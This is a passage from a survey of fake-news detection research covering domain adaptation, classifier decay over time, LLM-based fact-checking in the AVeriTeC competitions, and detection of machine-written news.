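Domain adaptation is the name for methods that help a model trained on one kind of material work on another. "Domain" can mean a topic, an event, a publisher or a whole dataset. A well-known example in this field is the event adversarial neural network, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *EANN*, designed for posts about newly breaking events. It has three parts:

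1. A feature extractor turns a post's text and image into a list of numbers.
2. A fake news detector uses those numbers to predict whether the post is fake.
3. An event discriminator uses the same numbers to predict which event the post is about.

During training, the discriminator gets better at identifying the event while the extractor learns to make this harder. At the same time, the extractor has to keep whatever helps the detector. Each training step changes the extractor's weights $\theta_f$ according to

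$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\frac{\partial L_e}{\partial \theta_f}\right),$$

where $L_d$ is the detector's error, $L_e$ is the discriminator's error, $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\lambda$ sets how much hiding the event matters. The minus sign before $\lambda$ means that the step lowers the detector's error but raises the discriminator's.

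If most training posts about Ebola are false, an ordinary classifier would learn that the word "Ebola" indicates a fake, and could then flag accurate posts about a later outbreak. Adversarial training pushes the feature extractor to ignore the word because it also identifies the event. The extractor could still use a phrase such as "share this before they delete it", since people use it about many events.

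*MDFEND* (Nan, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared a text-only version of this network, trained this time to hide the topic, with a plain convolutional network of the same structure. On Weibo posts about nine topics, the adversarial version had an F1 of 0.898, compared with 0.869 for the plain network. But all nine topics were in the training data, so the gain came from handling several known topics at once and does not show how well the method would work on a new one.

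The method can also hide only the differences between events in the training data. It would not remove a shortcut like the plagiarism score in FakeNewsAMT, because that score separates real from fake news in every topic. The extractor may also discard clues that are useful for only one topic. A related problem is negative transfer, where learning from old events makes a model worse on a dissimilar new one. *MetaDetector*, a later method tested on Weibo and Twitter data, is designed to reduce this problem by giving past events different weights. Its developers report that it helps most when the events differ greatly.

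Choudhry, Khatri and colleagues (2022), in *An Emotion-Aware Multi-Task Approach to Fake News and Rumour Detection*, gave their models a second task, predicting the emotion a text expresses, which should matter in any topic. They report consistent improvements within and between datasets. Another model supplied the emotion labels, so the method needs no extra human labelling.

### A mixture of topic experts

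Nan and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach to the adversarial network by giving their model, MDFEND, the topic of each post. They built a dataset for it, Weibo21, with 4,488 fake and 4,640 real posts. Weibo's moderators had judged the fake posts to be misinformation, and a separate verification service had confirmed the real ones. Ten experts assigned each post to a topic.

MDFEND processes a post as follows:

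1. BERT turns the words into lists of numbers.
2. Several small convolutional networks, called experts, each produce their own summary of the post. Nobody assigns an expert to a topic, and any specialisation develops during training.
3. Another small network, the gate, receives the post's topic and a summary of its text, and gives each expert a weight. The weights add up to 1.
4. The model adds up the experts' summaries according to their weights and uses the result to classify the post.

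In a simplified example, three experts give a post scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, where higher means more suspicious. If the post is about health, the gate might weight the scores by 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, for a total of about 0.69, compared with 0.5 for an equal average. For a military post with the same scores, the gate could give the most weight to a different expert, producing the opposite verdict.

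The table compares F1 scores on Weibo21. The "One topic" column gives scores for a separate convolutional network for each topic, and the other three columns give scores for models trained on all nine topics.

| Topic | Posts | Share fake | One topic | All topics | Adversarial | MDFEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 236 | 39% | 0.747 | 0.725 | 0.823 | 0.830 |
| Military | 343 | 65% | 0.778 | 0.884 | 0.927 | 0.939 |
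| Education | 491 | 51% | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.862 | 0.892 |
| Disasters | 776 | 76% | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.867 | 0.900 |
| Politics | 852 | 64% | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.871 | 0.887 |
| Health | 1,000 | 52% | 0.905 | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.940 |
| Finance | 1,321 | 27% | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.871 | 0.895 |
| Entertainment | 1,440 | 31% | 0.859 | 0.846 | 0.896 | 0.907 |
| Society | 2,669 | 55% | 0.873 | 0.854 | 0.888 | 0.898 |
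| Average over topics | | | 0.838 | 0.840 | 0.880 | 0.899 |

Simply combining the topics hardly changed the average score. The plain network improved a lot on military and financial news but got worse on the other seven topics, another case of negative transfer. MDFEND avoided this and had the highest score of the four on every topic.

Part of MDFEND's lead over the plain network may come from starting with BERT, since the plain network uses an older set of word vectors. MDFEND may also benefit from being given each post's topic, because the share of fakes varies from 27% in finance to 76% in disasters. A program that knew only the topic and always chose its more common label would be right on 62% of the posts, compared with 51% for one that called every post real. These differences between topics may simply reflect how the researchers collected the posts.

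This test, too, included only topics that were in the training data. MDFEND learns a separate list of numbers to represent each topic, so it would have none for a new topic. A user would have to file posts on it under an existing topic, and it is unclear how well the gate would then select experts.

### A 2026 test on propaganda

In *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026) used different sources for training and testing in a study of propaganda about the war in Ukraine. Propaganda overlaps with fake news but can consist largely of accurate reports that serve a one-sided message. The English part of their data had 3,219 articles from outlets that monitoring organisations had identified as propagandist and 1,004 from mainstream news sites. An earlier study of the same articles had reported 99.7% accuracy for RoBERTa, but Faye and colleagues suspected that such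 a high score would not carry over to other sources.

Their neurosymbolic model combines numbers learned from text with categories that people can interpret. It represents each article's words as a list of 300 numbers. Existing classifiers add the article's genre (reporting, opinion or satire), its topic, and counts of 23 persuasion techniques, such as exaggeration and loaded language. A small neural network then uses all of this to classify the article. The researchers hope that propagandists use similar techniques whichever site they write for.

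Faye and colleagues tested it on a random split and three harder ones. One of the harder splits had new sources in both classes. In the other two, only the mainstream outlets were new, and they differed from the training outlets in political leaning or credibility. The table gives accuracy, then F1.

| | Random | New sources | New politics | New credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and categories | 78.1% / 87.5 | 79.5% / 88.4 | 69.9% / 81.7 | 79.5% / 87.0 |
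| Text only | 79.5% / 88.5 | 20.5% / 0 | 79.5% / 88.5 | 20.5% / 0 |
| Always "propaganda" | 79.5% / 88.5 | 79.5% / 88.5 | 79.5% / 88.5 | 79.5% / 88.5 |

They conclude that the added categories make the model more robust, because the text-only version performed very badly on two of the splits. But a program would get exactly the same scores as the text-only version by calling every article propaganda on two splits and none on the other two. The text-only version apparently learned nothing useful on any split, including the random one, so it is a very weak baseline. The full model also never beat a program that calls every article propaganda.

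Testing on new sources is still a better design than a random split, and a stronger text model would make the results informative. RoBERTa had scored 99.7% on a random split of these articles, so its score on the new sources would show how much of that performance depended on recognising the outlets.

### Other platforms and languages

Most of these experiments changed the topic, publisher or dataset without changing the platform. The nine COVID-19 datasets are the main exception, since they include tweets, other social posts, headlines and articles. A model trained on the social posts in F scored 0.75 on the tweets in A and 0.81 on the article titles in I, so a classifier can still work on a format it was not trained on. But the datasets also differ in their claims, labels and base rates, and any of these differences could explain a low score in the table.

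A cleaner test would label claims that circulated on two platforms by the same rules, train a classifier on posts from one platform and test it on different claims from the other. None of the comparisons above does this, and none uses WhatsApp messages or videos. A classifier for video would also have to work from a transcript, and speech lacks the punctuation and formatting that helped many of the text models.

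The evidence on whether classifiers work in languages they were not trained on is also indirect. Nan and colleagues both trained and tested on Weibo21, which is in Chinese. Faye and colleagues studied propaganda outlets that publish in nine languages, but their experiment used only the English articles. Castillo and colleagues' 2013 test did use a new language, on Spanish tweets, but it was too small to show whether the model could recognise false news in Spanish.

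## Classifiers tested on news published after their training data

A platform can choose which topics and languages a classifier handles, but the posts it checks are always newer than the classifier's training data. Between training and use, people enter and leave the news, old hoaxes fade, and publishers open, close or change how they write.

### A name that changed sides

Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, looked at names in Weibo posts and counted how many of the posts mentioning each name were fake. For some names the share changed completely in 2018:

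| Name | Posts, 2010–2017 | Share fake | Posts, 2018 | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 29 | 3% | 144 | 67% |
| Lionel Messi | 8 | 0% | 95 | 89% |
| Nanjing | 158 | 69% | 51 | 8% |
| Hong Kong | 212 | 73% | 59 | 27% |

Consider a simple classifier that treats each word as separate evidence and multiplies the odds that a post is fake by a factor for that word. The training posts, from 2010 to 2017, have about one fake for every three real posts. Among those that mention Trump, there is one fake for 28 real posts. The factor for Trump's name is therefore

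$$\frac{1/28}{1/3} \approx 0.11.$$

Suppose the other words in a new post give odds of 3 to 1 that it is fake, a probability of 0.75. Trump's name lowers the odds to about 0.32, a probability of 0.24, so the program classifies the post as real. In 2018 there was about one fake for every four real posts overall, but among posts about Trump there were two fakes for every real one. The name should therefore have multiplied the odds by about 8, giving a probability of 0.96.

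Zhu and colleagues chose these names as illustrations, so the table doesn't show how common such reversals are. The counts for Trump and Messi before 2018 are also very small, but a classifier can still learn from 29 posts, and the reversals for Nanjing and Hong Kong are based on more data.

Horne, Nørregaard and Adali (2019), in *Robust Fake News Detection Over Time and Attack*, distinguish two kinds of change. If $x$ is an article's features and $y$ its label, then at time $t$

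$$p_t(x,y) = p_t(y \mid x)\,p_t(x).$$

New topics and vocabulary change $p_t(x)$, the distribution of texts that the classifier receives. The reversal for Trump's name changes $p_t(y \mid x)$, what a feature indicates about the label. Horne and colleagues expected mostly the first kind of change in news, because they thought the second would require unreliable publishers to start producing proper journalism. That is plausible for writing style, but the Weibo counts suggest that what a name indicates can change without any such improvement.

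### Forty weeks of news from 48 publishers

Measuring how a classifier's performance changes over time requires articles collected in the same way over a long period. The NELA collections provide these. *NELA-GT-2018* has 713,534 articles from 194 outlets, published between February and November 2018. *NELA-GT-2019* covers the same 194 outlets and 66 more. *NELA-GT-2020* (Gruppi, Horne and Adalı, 2021) has nearly 1.8 million articles from 519 outlets. The whole series, including later releases and a 2017 forerunner, has more than 6.1 million articles.

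The labels apply to outlets, so an article from a rated outlet has a label as soon as it is published. The 2018 release combined ratings from eight organisations, but 40 of the outlets had no rating from any of them.

Horne and colleagues selected 48 of these publishers that cover US politics: 16 mainstream, 16 unreliable and 16 biased. The biased ones, such as *Daily Kos*, mix news with opinion but rarely publish outright conspiracy theories. The researchers described each article with nearly 200 measurements, including punctuation, sentence length, emotional words and whether the outlet had a Wikipedia page. They trained random forests on two weeks of articles from February 2018 and tested them on articles from every following week until November.

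| AUC | Unreliable or mainstream | Biased or mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Same two weeks as the training data | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 38 weeks later | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Same two weeks, publishers not in training | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The decline was gradual and slower than the researchers had expected. Performance fell much faster when the classifier used only measurements of writing style, with the AUC for unreliable outlets dropping by about 0.20. It fell less with the full set of measurements, but one of the most useful in that set was the Wikipedia measurement, which describes the publisher rather than the article.

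Retraining the forests every week recovered most of the loss. By the end of the period, it had raised the AUC by up to 0.08 for unreliable outlets and 0.07 for biased ones. The forests did nearly as well when trained on only the latest eight weeks as when trained on everything since February.

Weekly retraining was possible only because each article took its label from its publisher. Fact-checkers' verdicts take time to arrive, so a team that relied on them would have few for the most recent weeks.

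Horne and colleagues also simulated publishers that try to avoid detection. When unreliable outlets mixed mainstream text into their articles, a classifier that was never retrained did worse, while one retrained every week recovered within a few weeks. Retraining did not help when outlets stopped the researchers from collecting their articles, because the classifier lacked recent examples. The simulated publishers kept to one tactic, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they changed tactics after each retraining. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot tell a well-written lie from the truth.

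### When a later date is an easy test

Some studies have found even less decay, such as Verma's test of ISOT classifiers on later articles. In both that test and the 48-publisher test, the training articles and the later articles came from the same outlets, so a classifier could do well by recognising the outlet.

The results for new publishers support this explanation. Switching to new publishers lowered the classifiers' average AUC about as much as waiting 38 weeks did. Their scores on new publishers also declined less over time, which suggests that the decline on familiar publishers came partly from changes in those outlets' habits. But the AUC on new publishers ranged from about 0.40, worse than guessing, to 1.0, depending on which ten publishers Horne and colleagues left out.

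Datasets of social-media posts usually have no such fixed set of publishers, and newer posts are often about new events. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023), in *It's about Time*, re-tested existing models on four rumour datasets, training on older posts and testing on newer ones. They found that random splits had overestimated performance for every model and dataset, and attributed this to topics that appeared in both training and test data. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023) found that models that also use the context around a post still depend too much on the original post when a rumour is new.

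*Temporal Generalizability in Multimodal Misinformation Detection* (Stepanova and Ross, 2023) tested classifiers on later posts from Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts with text and images, and found that F1 averaged over the classes fell by 7–8%. The study separated the effect of changes in content from that of changes in how common each class was, and found that content had the stronger effect on recall. Performance fell less for some classes, including manipulated content, than for others.

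Results from splitting training and test data by date are hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how many of the publishers, events and users in the test data appeared in the training data.

### Training a second model to absorb the names

Zhu and colleagues tried to stop detectors from relying on names such as Trump's. Deleting every name would be simple but would make many posts unintelligible. Their method, entity debiasing, instead trains a second model alongside the detector:

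1. A program finds the names of people, places and organisations in each post.
2. The second model receives only these names and produces a score $r_E$ for how likely the post is to be fake.
3. The detector receives the whole post and produces its own score $r_P$.
4. During training, the program combines the two scores into one prediction, where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a score into a probability:

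$$\hat{y} = \sigma(0.8\,r_P + 0.2\,r_E).$$

5. Training adjusts both models to reduce the error of the combined prediction. It also penalises the names-only model for its own errors, so that this model learns what the names predict.
6. After training, the researchers discard the names-only model and use $\sigma(r_P)$.

In the Trump example, the names-only model learns that his name goes with real posts. This lowers the combined score for those posts, so training pushes the detector less toward learning the same link. Once the names-only model is removed, the prediction depends more on the other words, which suggested the post was fake. The detector still receives the name as input, though, and may still rely on it.

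The researchers added this procedure to five detectors, trained them on items published up to 2017, and tested them on items from 2018. The items were Weibo posts and the celebrity articles in GossipCop. Each score is F1 averaged over the two classes and over ten runs.

| Detector | Weibo, original | Weibo, debiased | GossipCop, original | GossipCop, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.717 | 0.732 | 0.773 | 0.784 |
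| Adversarial network | 0.716 | 0.737 | 0.793 | 0.794 |
| MDFEND | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.791 | 0.797 |
| BERT | 0.760 | 0.771 | 0.787 | 0.797 |
| BERT with emotion features | 0.759 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.801 |

The gains are consistent but small. Zhu and colleagues think they are smaller on GossipCop because its articles are about five times as long as the Weibo posts and give a detector more to use besides names. They also deleted or masked some words at random during training, which may explain part of the improvement.

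The test was also slightly easier than real use because the validation data, like the test data, came from 2018. The researchers could use labelled items from the test period to decide when to stop training. A team starting work on next year's news would have no labelled items from that year.

They then ran the detectors on ten months of data from a working Chinese detection system, with 30,977 real items and 774 fakes. For business reasons they published only relative improvements, so nobody outside the company can tell how many false alarms the system produces. F1 on fake items rose by between 1.1% and 6.5%, and by 2.4% for the best detector, BERT with emotion features. A 2.4% gain would raise an F1 of 0.40, for example, to about 0.41.

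### Forecasting next quarter's topics

Some hoaxes come back on a schedule. In 2019 a Weibo post asked people to help find a student who had lost an admission ticket for the college entrance exam on the number 104 bus. A year later nearly the same appeal circulated with the same name, but the bus was now the number 818. Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Learn over Past, Evolve for Future*, use such patterns to decide which old posts a classifier should learn most from:

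1. A language model turns each news item into a list of numbers.
2. A clustering program groups similar items into topics, and the researchers drop topics with fewer than 30 items.
3. For each topic, they calculate its share of the news in every past quarter.
4. A forecasting program fits a trend and a seasonal pattern to these shares and predicts the next quarter's.
5. Items on topics that should become more common get a weight above 1, up to a maximum of 2. Items on fading topics get a lower weight, down to 0.3, and topics without a clear pattern keep a weight of 1.
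6. The classifier trains on the weighted items, so an error on an item with a weight of 1.5 counts three times as much as an error on one with a weight of 0.5.

They tested this on equal numbers of fake and real news items from a Chinese detection system, covering 2016 to 2020. For each quarter of 2020, they validated on the quarter before it and trained on everything earlier, which is closer to real use than the split in the debiasing study.

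| Average F1 | BERT | Adversarial network | BERT with forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.834 | 0.833 | 0.840 |
| Second quarter | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.901 |
| Third quarter | 0.877 | 0.870 | 0.882 |
| Fourth quarter | 0.846 | 0.865 | 0.878 |
| Whole year | 0.863 | 0.865 | 0.875 |

Nearly two thirds of the improvement over plain BERT comes from the fourth quarter. The gains in the other three quarters are below 0.01, so a different random seed might account for them. Simpler rules, such as giving more weight to the latest quarter or to the same quarter in earlier years, did not help on average.

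Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot predict topics that have never appeared before. It still raised F1 on new topics, from 0.873 with plain BERT to 0.885, perhaps because the classifier had learned less from fading topics. Plain BERT had scored lower on existing topics, at 0.843, so unfamiliar topics are apparently not always harder to classify, although the two groups also had different shares of fakes.

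### RealTimeNews-25

*Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduces RealTimeNews-25, a dataset for testing on more recent news. It has 3,487 items from June 2024 to September 2025, 1,963 real and 1,524 fake. The real items come from outlets such as the BBC and NBC News. A language model produced the fakes by editing real items, and people checked that each one contained an error. In one case, a report that the German president would hand Chancellor Scholz a certificate of dismissal became a report about President Macron and a French prime minister named Dupont.

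Wei and colleagues also built a detector called EASE, which tries three kinds of evidence in turn:

1. It searches the web up to three times, and a language model judges whether the results are sufficient to decide the case.
2. If they are not, EASE asks a language model to reason from general knowledge, for instance that the capital of Venezuela is Caracas. Another model judges whether this reasoning is reliable.
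3. If the reasoning is unreliable too, EASE relies on the tone of the item, such as alarmist or emotional wording.

EASE was compared with other detectors on the new data and on three older datasets. DEFAME also searches for evidence, while the adversarial network and MIMoE-FND, a mixture-of-experts model, use only the news item itself.

| Accuracy | Weibo | Weibo21 | GossipCop | RealTimeNews-25 |
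|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label every time | 50.2% | 50.8% | 79.9% | 56.3% |
| Adversarial network | 82.7% | 87.0% | 86.4% | 49.9% |
| MIMoE-FND | 92.8% | 95.6% | 89.5% | 50.1% |
| DEFAME | 83.1% | 81.9% | 82.2% | 69.8% |
| EASE | 93.3% | 96.2% | 90.4% | 75.6% |

MIMoE-FND scored above 89% on all the older datasets but did worse on the new dataset than a program that labels every item real. Its scores imply that it flagged about 18% of the fake items and 25% of the real ones as fake.

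The dates cannot be the only reason for this. A fake made by editing a BBC report keeps much of the BBC's style, so a detector trained to recognize the style of gossip sites or Weibo users would probably miss it even if the fake dated from the same year as the training data. To isolate the effect of time, researchers would need older fakes made in the same way.

EASE beat DEFAME by nearly six points, partly because Wei and colleagues counted "not enough information" as "fake". DEFAME gave that answer for 45.6% of the items. A fact-checker might prefer it to a guess based on tone.

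EASE's fallbacks seem to help when evidence is scarce. Its accuracy was 60.7% with web evidence alone and 65.9% with the reasoning step added. Adding tone raised it to 75.6%, a surprisingly large gain given that tone alone scored only 53.5%. The language model that made the fakes sometimes changed the writing style, which may have left traces that the tone step could use. Relying on tone can also cause errors. EASE accepted a false claim that climate change does not make hurricanes more dangerous, because the item was calmly worded and cited the World Meteorological Organization.

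These figures are for the whole dataset, most of which had evidence available. Wei and colleagues found no reliable evidence for 37 items in a sample of 100, compared with 15 to 21 in samples from the older datasets. A search can often find the true report that a fake was edited from, but a wholly invented story has no such report.

EASE's scores imply that it catches about 75% of fake items and wrongly flags about 24% of real ones. If only 1% of items were fake, about 3% of the items it flagged would be fake.

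### Training cutoffs

Wei and colleagues chose recent news partly because a language model's training text may already cover anything older than the model's training cutoff, the date at which that text ends. LIAR-New starts in late September 2021 for the same reason. A high score on GossipCop's articles from 2017 could therefore come partly from memorization. Memorization is less likely to help with RealTimeNews-25, because most of its articles are from after the cutoffs of the models that Wei and colleagues used. The drop in scores from the old datasets to the new one may thus combine the effects of newer events, a different way of making fakes, and the loss of memorized answers.

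A dataset provides this protection only temporarily. The training data for models built in 2026 may well include reports of the events in RealTimeNews-25, and possibly the dataset itself, which is public. Scores from those models would then not be comparable with the 2025 scores, even though the test items were the same.

Smaller models also have training cutoffs. Zhu and colleagues tested on Weibo posts from 2018 using a Chinese version of BERT released in 2019. Its pretraining data did not include the labels, but may have included text written during or after the test period, which would not have been available to a detector running in 2018.

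Web search creates a similar problem for any model, whatever its cutoff. Wei and colleagues hid each item's original source from EASE, but a search could still return articles that other outlets published later. Someone checking a story from June 2024 on the day it appeared would not have had them. A stricter test would allow only pages that existed when the item came out, or record each detector's answer that day and score it once a verdict was available.

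## Language models as fact-checkers and as writers of fake news

AVeriTeC, a series of fact-checking competitions that began in 2024, allows entrants to use only evidence from pages that existed before the claim. Most entrants build their systems around large language models, which can judge a claim without training on thousands of labelled articles. The same models can also write convincing fake news in seconds, so detectors have a new kind of material to handle.

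A language model can judge a claim using only what it learned in training. The user supplies the claim, perhaps with the speaker's name, and asks for a verdict, which can't reflect events after the model's training cutoff. With evidence retrieval, a program searches for documents and the model bases its verdict on them.

### Checking a claim about greenhouse gases

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) built AVeriTeC, the dataset behind the competitions, from 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. For each claim, annotators wrote the questions a checker would need to answer, found the answers online, and chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence (which includes cherry-picking). They agreed fairly well on the verdicts (kappa = 0.619).

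In November 2020 the US congressman Morgan Griffith claimed that the country had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. A typical system would check this as follows:

1. A language model turns the claim into questions, such as how much the United States emitted in 2007, when emissions fell, and whether they rose again.
2. A search program ranks passages from many documents. One common method, BM25, favours passages that share rare words with the question. Another turns passages and questions into lists of numbers and looks for similar ones.
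3. The model answers each question from the best passages. Emissions were 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 and 6,472 million in 2017, and carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018.
4. The model considers all the answers together and gives a verdict.

The annotators chose "conflicting evidence", but "supported" would also be defensible, because even if emissions of all greenhouse gases had risen by 3.4% in 2018, they would still have been about 9% below their 2007 level. A system that answered "supported" would get no credit.

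Some systems search before they write any questions. The one in *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) uses a language model to write imaginary fact-checking articles about the claim, then searches for real documents that resemble them.

### When small detectors were still ahead

Early language models were worse at detecting fake news than small classifiers. In *Bad Actor, Good Advisor* (2024), Hu, Sheng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 could often explain what was suspicious about a fake article but classified news less accurately than a fine-tuned BERT. They thought the model had trouble choosing among its arguments and combining them into a conclusion.

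In a system called ARG, a small model receives a large language model's explanations along with the article and learns which ones to use. A cheaper version, ARG-D, learns from ARG and then works without the large model. On two datasets, both did better than small models alone, large models alone and earlier systems that combined them.

This comparison is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and it had to answer without looking anything up. BERT also had the advantage of being trained on examples from the same datasets, so it could learn whatever shortcuts they contained.

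### What the AVeriTeC scores count as correct

In the AVeriTeC competitions, a system gets credit for a claim only if its verdict matches the annotators' and its evidence is close enough to theirs. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports on the first competition. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) covers the second, which allowed only openly available models that could run on one graphics card and check a claim in a minute. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of a 2026 competition on claims that combine text with images.

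| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | Text | Text | Text and images |
| Number in the test | about 2,200 | 1,000 | 352 |
| Measure of evidence | Matching words | Matching facts | Matching facts and images |
| Minimum evidence score | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Organisers' baseline | 11% | 20.2% | 11.4% |
| Winner | 63% | 33.2% | 54.6% |

These percentages do not show a trend, because the claims, the permitted models and the scoring all changed. The 2024 measure of evidence was especially poor. It compared the wording of a system's questions and answers with the annotators', and its scores barely correlated with human ratings of the same evidence. In one case, the system's figures contradicted the annotators', but the evidence still scored well because the wording was similar. Repeating a question could also raise a system's score slightly.

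For 2025 the organisers had a language model split the annotators' evidence into single facts and check each one:

$$\text{evidence score} = \frac{\text{annotators' facts that the system's evidence supports}}{\text{all of the annotators' facts}}$$

Suppose the greenhouse claim has three facts: the 2007 figure, the 2017 figure and the rise in 2018. A system that finds the first two scores 0.67 and passes the evidence test. But it would probably answer "supported", because it missed the 2018 rise, which complicates the claim.

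The new measure correlated at about 0.4 with human ratings of how much of the annotators' evidence a system had found. It can still penalise good evidence from other sources. Human raters considered 79% of the evidence mostly or very relevant, although 41% of it covered little or none of the annotators' evidence.

The restriction to small models may not explain the lower scores in 2025. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced the winning system's 14-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o, the score fell from 33.2% to 26.9%. But they had not adapted the system to GPT-4o, so the result is weak evidence of how well a larger model could do.

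About 78% of the 2026 test claims were false, so a program that always answered "refuted" would get more than three quarters of the verdicts right. The winner's score of 54.6% therefore probably reflects the difficulty of finding the required evidence more than that of choosing a verdict.

Systems did much worse when the right answer was neither "supported" nor "refuted". The 2024 winner got credit for 73% of refuted claims and 64% of supported ones, but only 19% of those with conflicting evidence and 12% of those without enough evidence. In 2025 no system exceeded 10% on either of these rarer verdicts. Some teams had stopped their systems from giving them, since language models tended to overuse them. Excluding them makes sense in a competition where most claims are false, but a fact-checker working on breaking news often needs to know that the evidence is insufficient.

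Numbers were another weakness in 2025. The winner got credit for 17% of numerical claims, compared with 40% of claims about events or properties.

To find out how often label-based scoring rejects a sound answer, Thibault and colleagues had two experts examine 100 of GPT-4's answers on LIAR-New that disagreed with PolitiFact's verdicts. The experts agreed that the reasoning was valid in 55 and invalid in 30. PolitiFact had rated one of the statements false because it came from a fake video, but the text never mentioned the video and would have been true on its own. Among 100 answers that matched PolitiFact's verdicts, the experts agreed that the reasoning was invalid in only one.

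### New claims or published fact-checks

Search engines index fact-checking sites, so a model with web access may find a journalist's verdict instead of working one out. The clearest evidence on how often this happens comes from DeVerna and colleagues, who tested 15 models, the most capable of them on about 6,000 PolitiFact claims. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did not consistently beat comparable standard models. One did slightly worse, and among those that did better, the average gain in F1 was only 0.06. Search raised F1 by 0.50 for GPT-4o and by 0.35 for its smaller version.

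With search, 46% of GPT-4o's answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim, or about seven in ten of the answers that contained any link. More answers may have relied on a published verdict, since a model can use a page without citing it and both GPT models often cited other fact-checking sites. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from finding a published verdict. Google's Gemini 2.0 models almost never cited a page and did worse with search than without it.

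DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database they had built. The right summary was among the top three search results 96% of the time, and GPT-4o's F1 reached 0.90. But the summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, so the model mainly had to recognise the right one and copy its verdict. This helps when an old hoax returns, but not with a claim that nobody has checked. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test breaking news.

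In the 2024 AVeriTeC competition, the organisers gave entrants a collection of web pages for each claim so that they would not have to pay for searches. Because of a date-format error, the collections for some of the last 1,215 test claims included pages published after the claim, among them fact-checks of it. The first 1,000 claims were unaffected, so the two groups can be roughly compared.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues concluded that the error had not greatly affected any group of entrants, but their figures suggest that it had some effect. Among the systems that teams described in papers, the 12 that used the organisers' collections scored on average five points higher on the later claims than on the earlier ones, while the three that searched Google directly did not improve on average. The two sets of claims also differ in other ways, so the error may not explain the whole gap.

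The winner's score rose only from 61% to 64%, so the best system could evidently check many claims without a published fact-check. The 2026 organisers excluded fact-checking sites from the evidence they supplied, and the winner still got credit for more than half of the claims.

In these competitions, however, the organisers guaranteed that the necessary evidence was there to find. They added the annotators' own sources to each collection, and wrote some of the search queries using the annotators' questions and answers. Without this help, finding evidence is much harder. A small test with 20 claims, which Akhtar and colleagues extended, counted how often a search found everything needed for a verdict:

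| Search queries | Claims with complete evidence |
|---|---|
| The claim itself | 6 of 20 |
| Questions written by a language model | 9 of 20 |
| Questions written by annotators | 16 of 20 |
| The organisers' full set of queries | 19 of 20 |

A system checking a new claim can use only the first two methods, and each found complete evidence for fewer than half of the claims. The sample is small, and newer models may write better questions, but search has also helped only modestly in other studies. For example, GPT-4 with search had mixed results across Thibault and colleagues' datasets, and EASE had limited accuracy on RealTimeNews-25 when it used only web evidence.

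### Grover and the difference between machine-written and false

Language models also produce fake news, and researchers first tried to detect it by its style. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), Rowan Zellers and colleagues introduced Grover, a model that writes a complete news article from details such as a headline, a date and the name of an outlet. They trained detectors to tell Grover's articles from human-written news. The detector built from Grover was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best detector built from another model.

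In this test, every machine-written article counted as fake and every human-written one as real. The labels therefore recorded who wrote each text, just as ISOT's labels record which outlet published an article.

*The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2020) reports a test of whether stylometry, which identifies a text's origin from its writing style, can also detect false information. Tal Schuster and colleagues used language models to complete or edit news text, sometimes legitimately and sometimes to insert false information. Detectors could identify machine-written text, but they could not reliably separate the false versions from the legitimate ones. People may write differently when they are trying to deceive, but a language model's style stays much the same whether its statements are true or false. For example, inserting the word "not" can reverse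 a sentence's meaning while hardly changing its style.

### Detectors that flag truthful machine-written news

A detector that treats machine style as a sign of falsehood will also flag honest uses of a language model. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*. They had ChatGPT write new fake articles from the headlines and descriptions of human-written fake stories in FakeNewsNet. For example, ChatGPT turned a story about Kim Kardashian and Kanye West installing a panic room into one that added a home spa.

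Su and colleagues trained BERT and similar models on human-written real news, human-written fakes and ChatGPT's fakes. The detectors caught nearly all of ChatGPT's fakes but far fewer of the human ones. The researchers then had ChatGPT paraphrase real articles and tested the detectors on these truthful versions. The table shows the share of the celebrity news that each detector classified correctly before and after the researchers added truthful paraphrases to the training data.

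| Detector | ChatGPT fakes | Human fakes, before | Human fakes, after | Truthful paraphrases, before | Truthful paraphrases, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, large | 99.9% | 78.0% | 84.5% | 24.2% | 90.7% |
| BERT, large | 99.4% | 70.1% | 77.9% | 52.6% | 89.5% |
| DeBERTa, large | 99.9% | 67.6% | 77.4% | 38.4% | 94.1% |

The large RoBERTa model wrongly flagged about three quarters of the truthful paraphrases as fake. The training data largely explain this bias, which Su and colleagues describe as unexpected. Every machine-written article in the original training set was fake, so machine style was a completely reliable sign of a fake. Adding truthful machine-written articles changed that, and most detectors also got better at catching human-written fakes.

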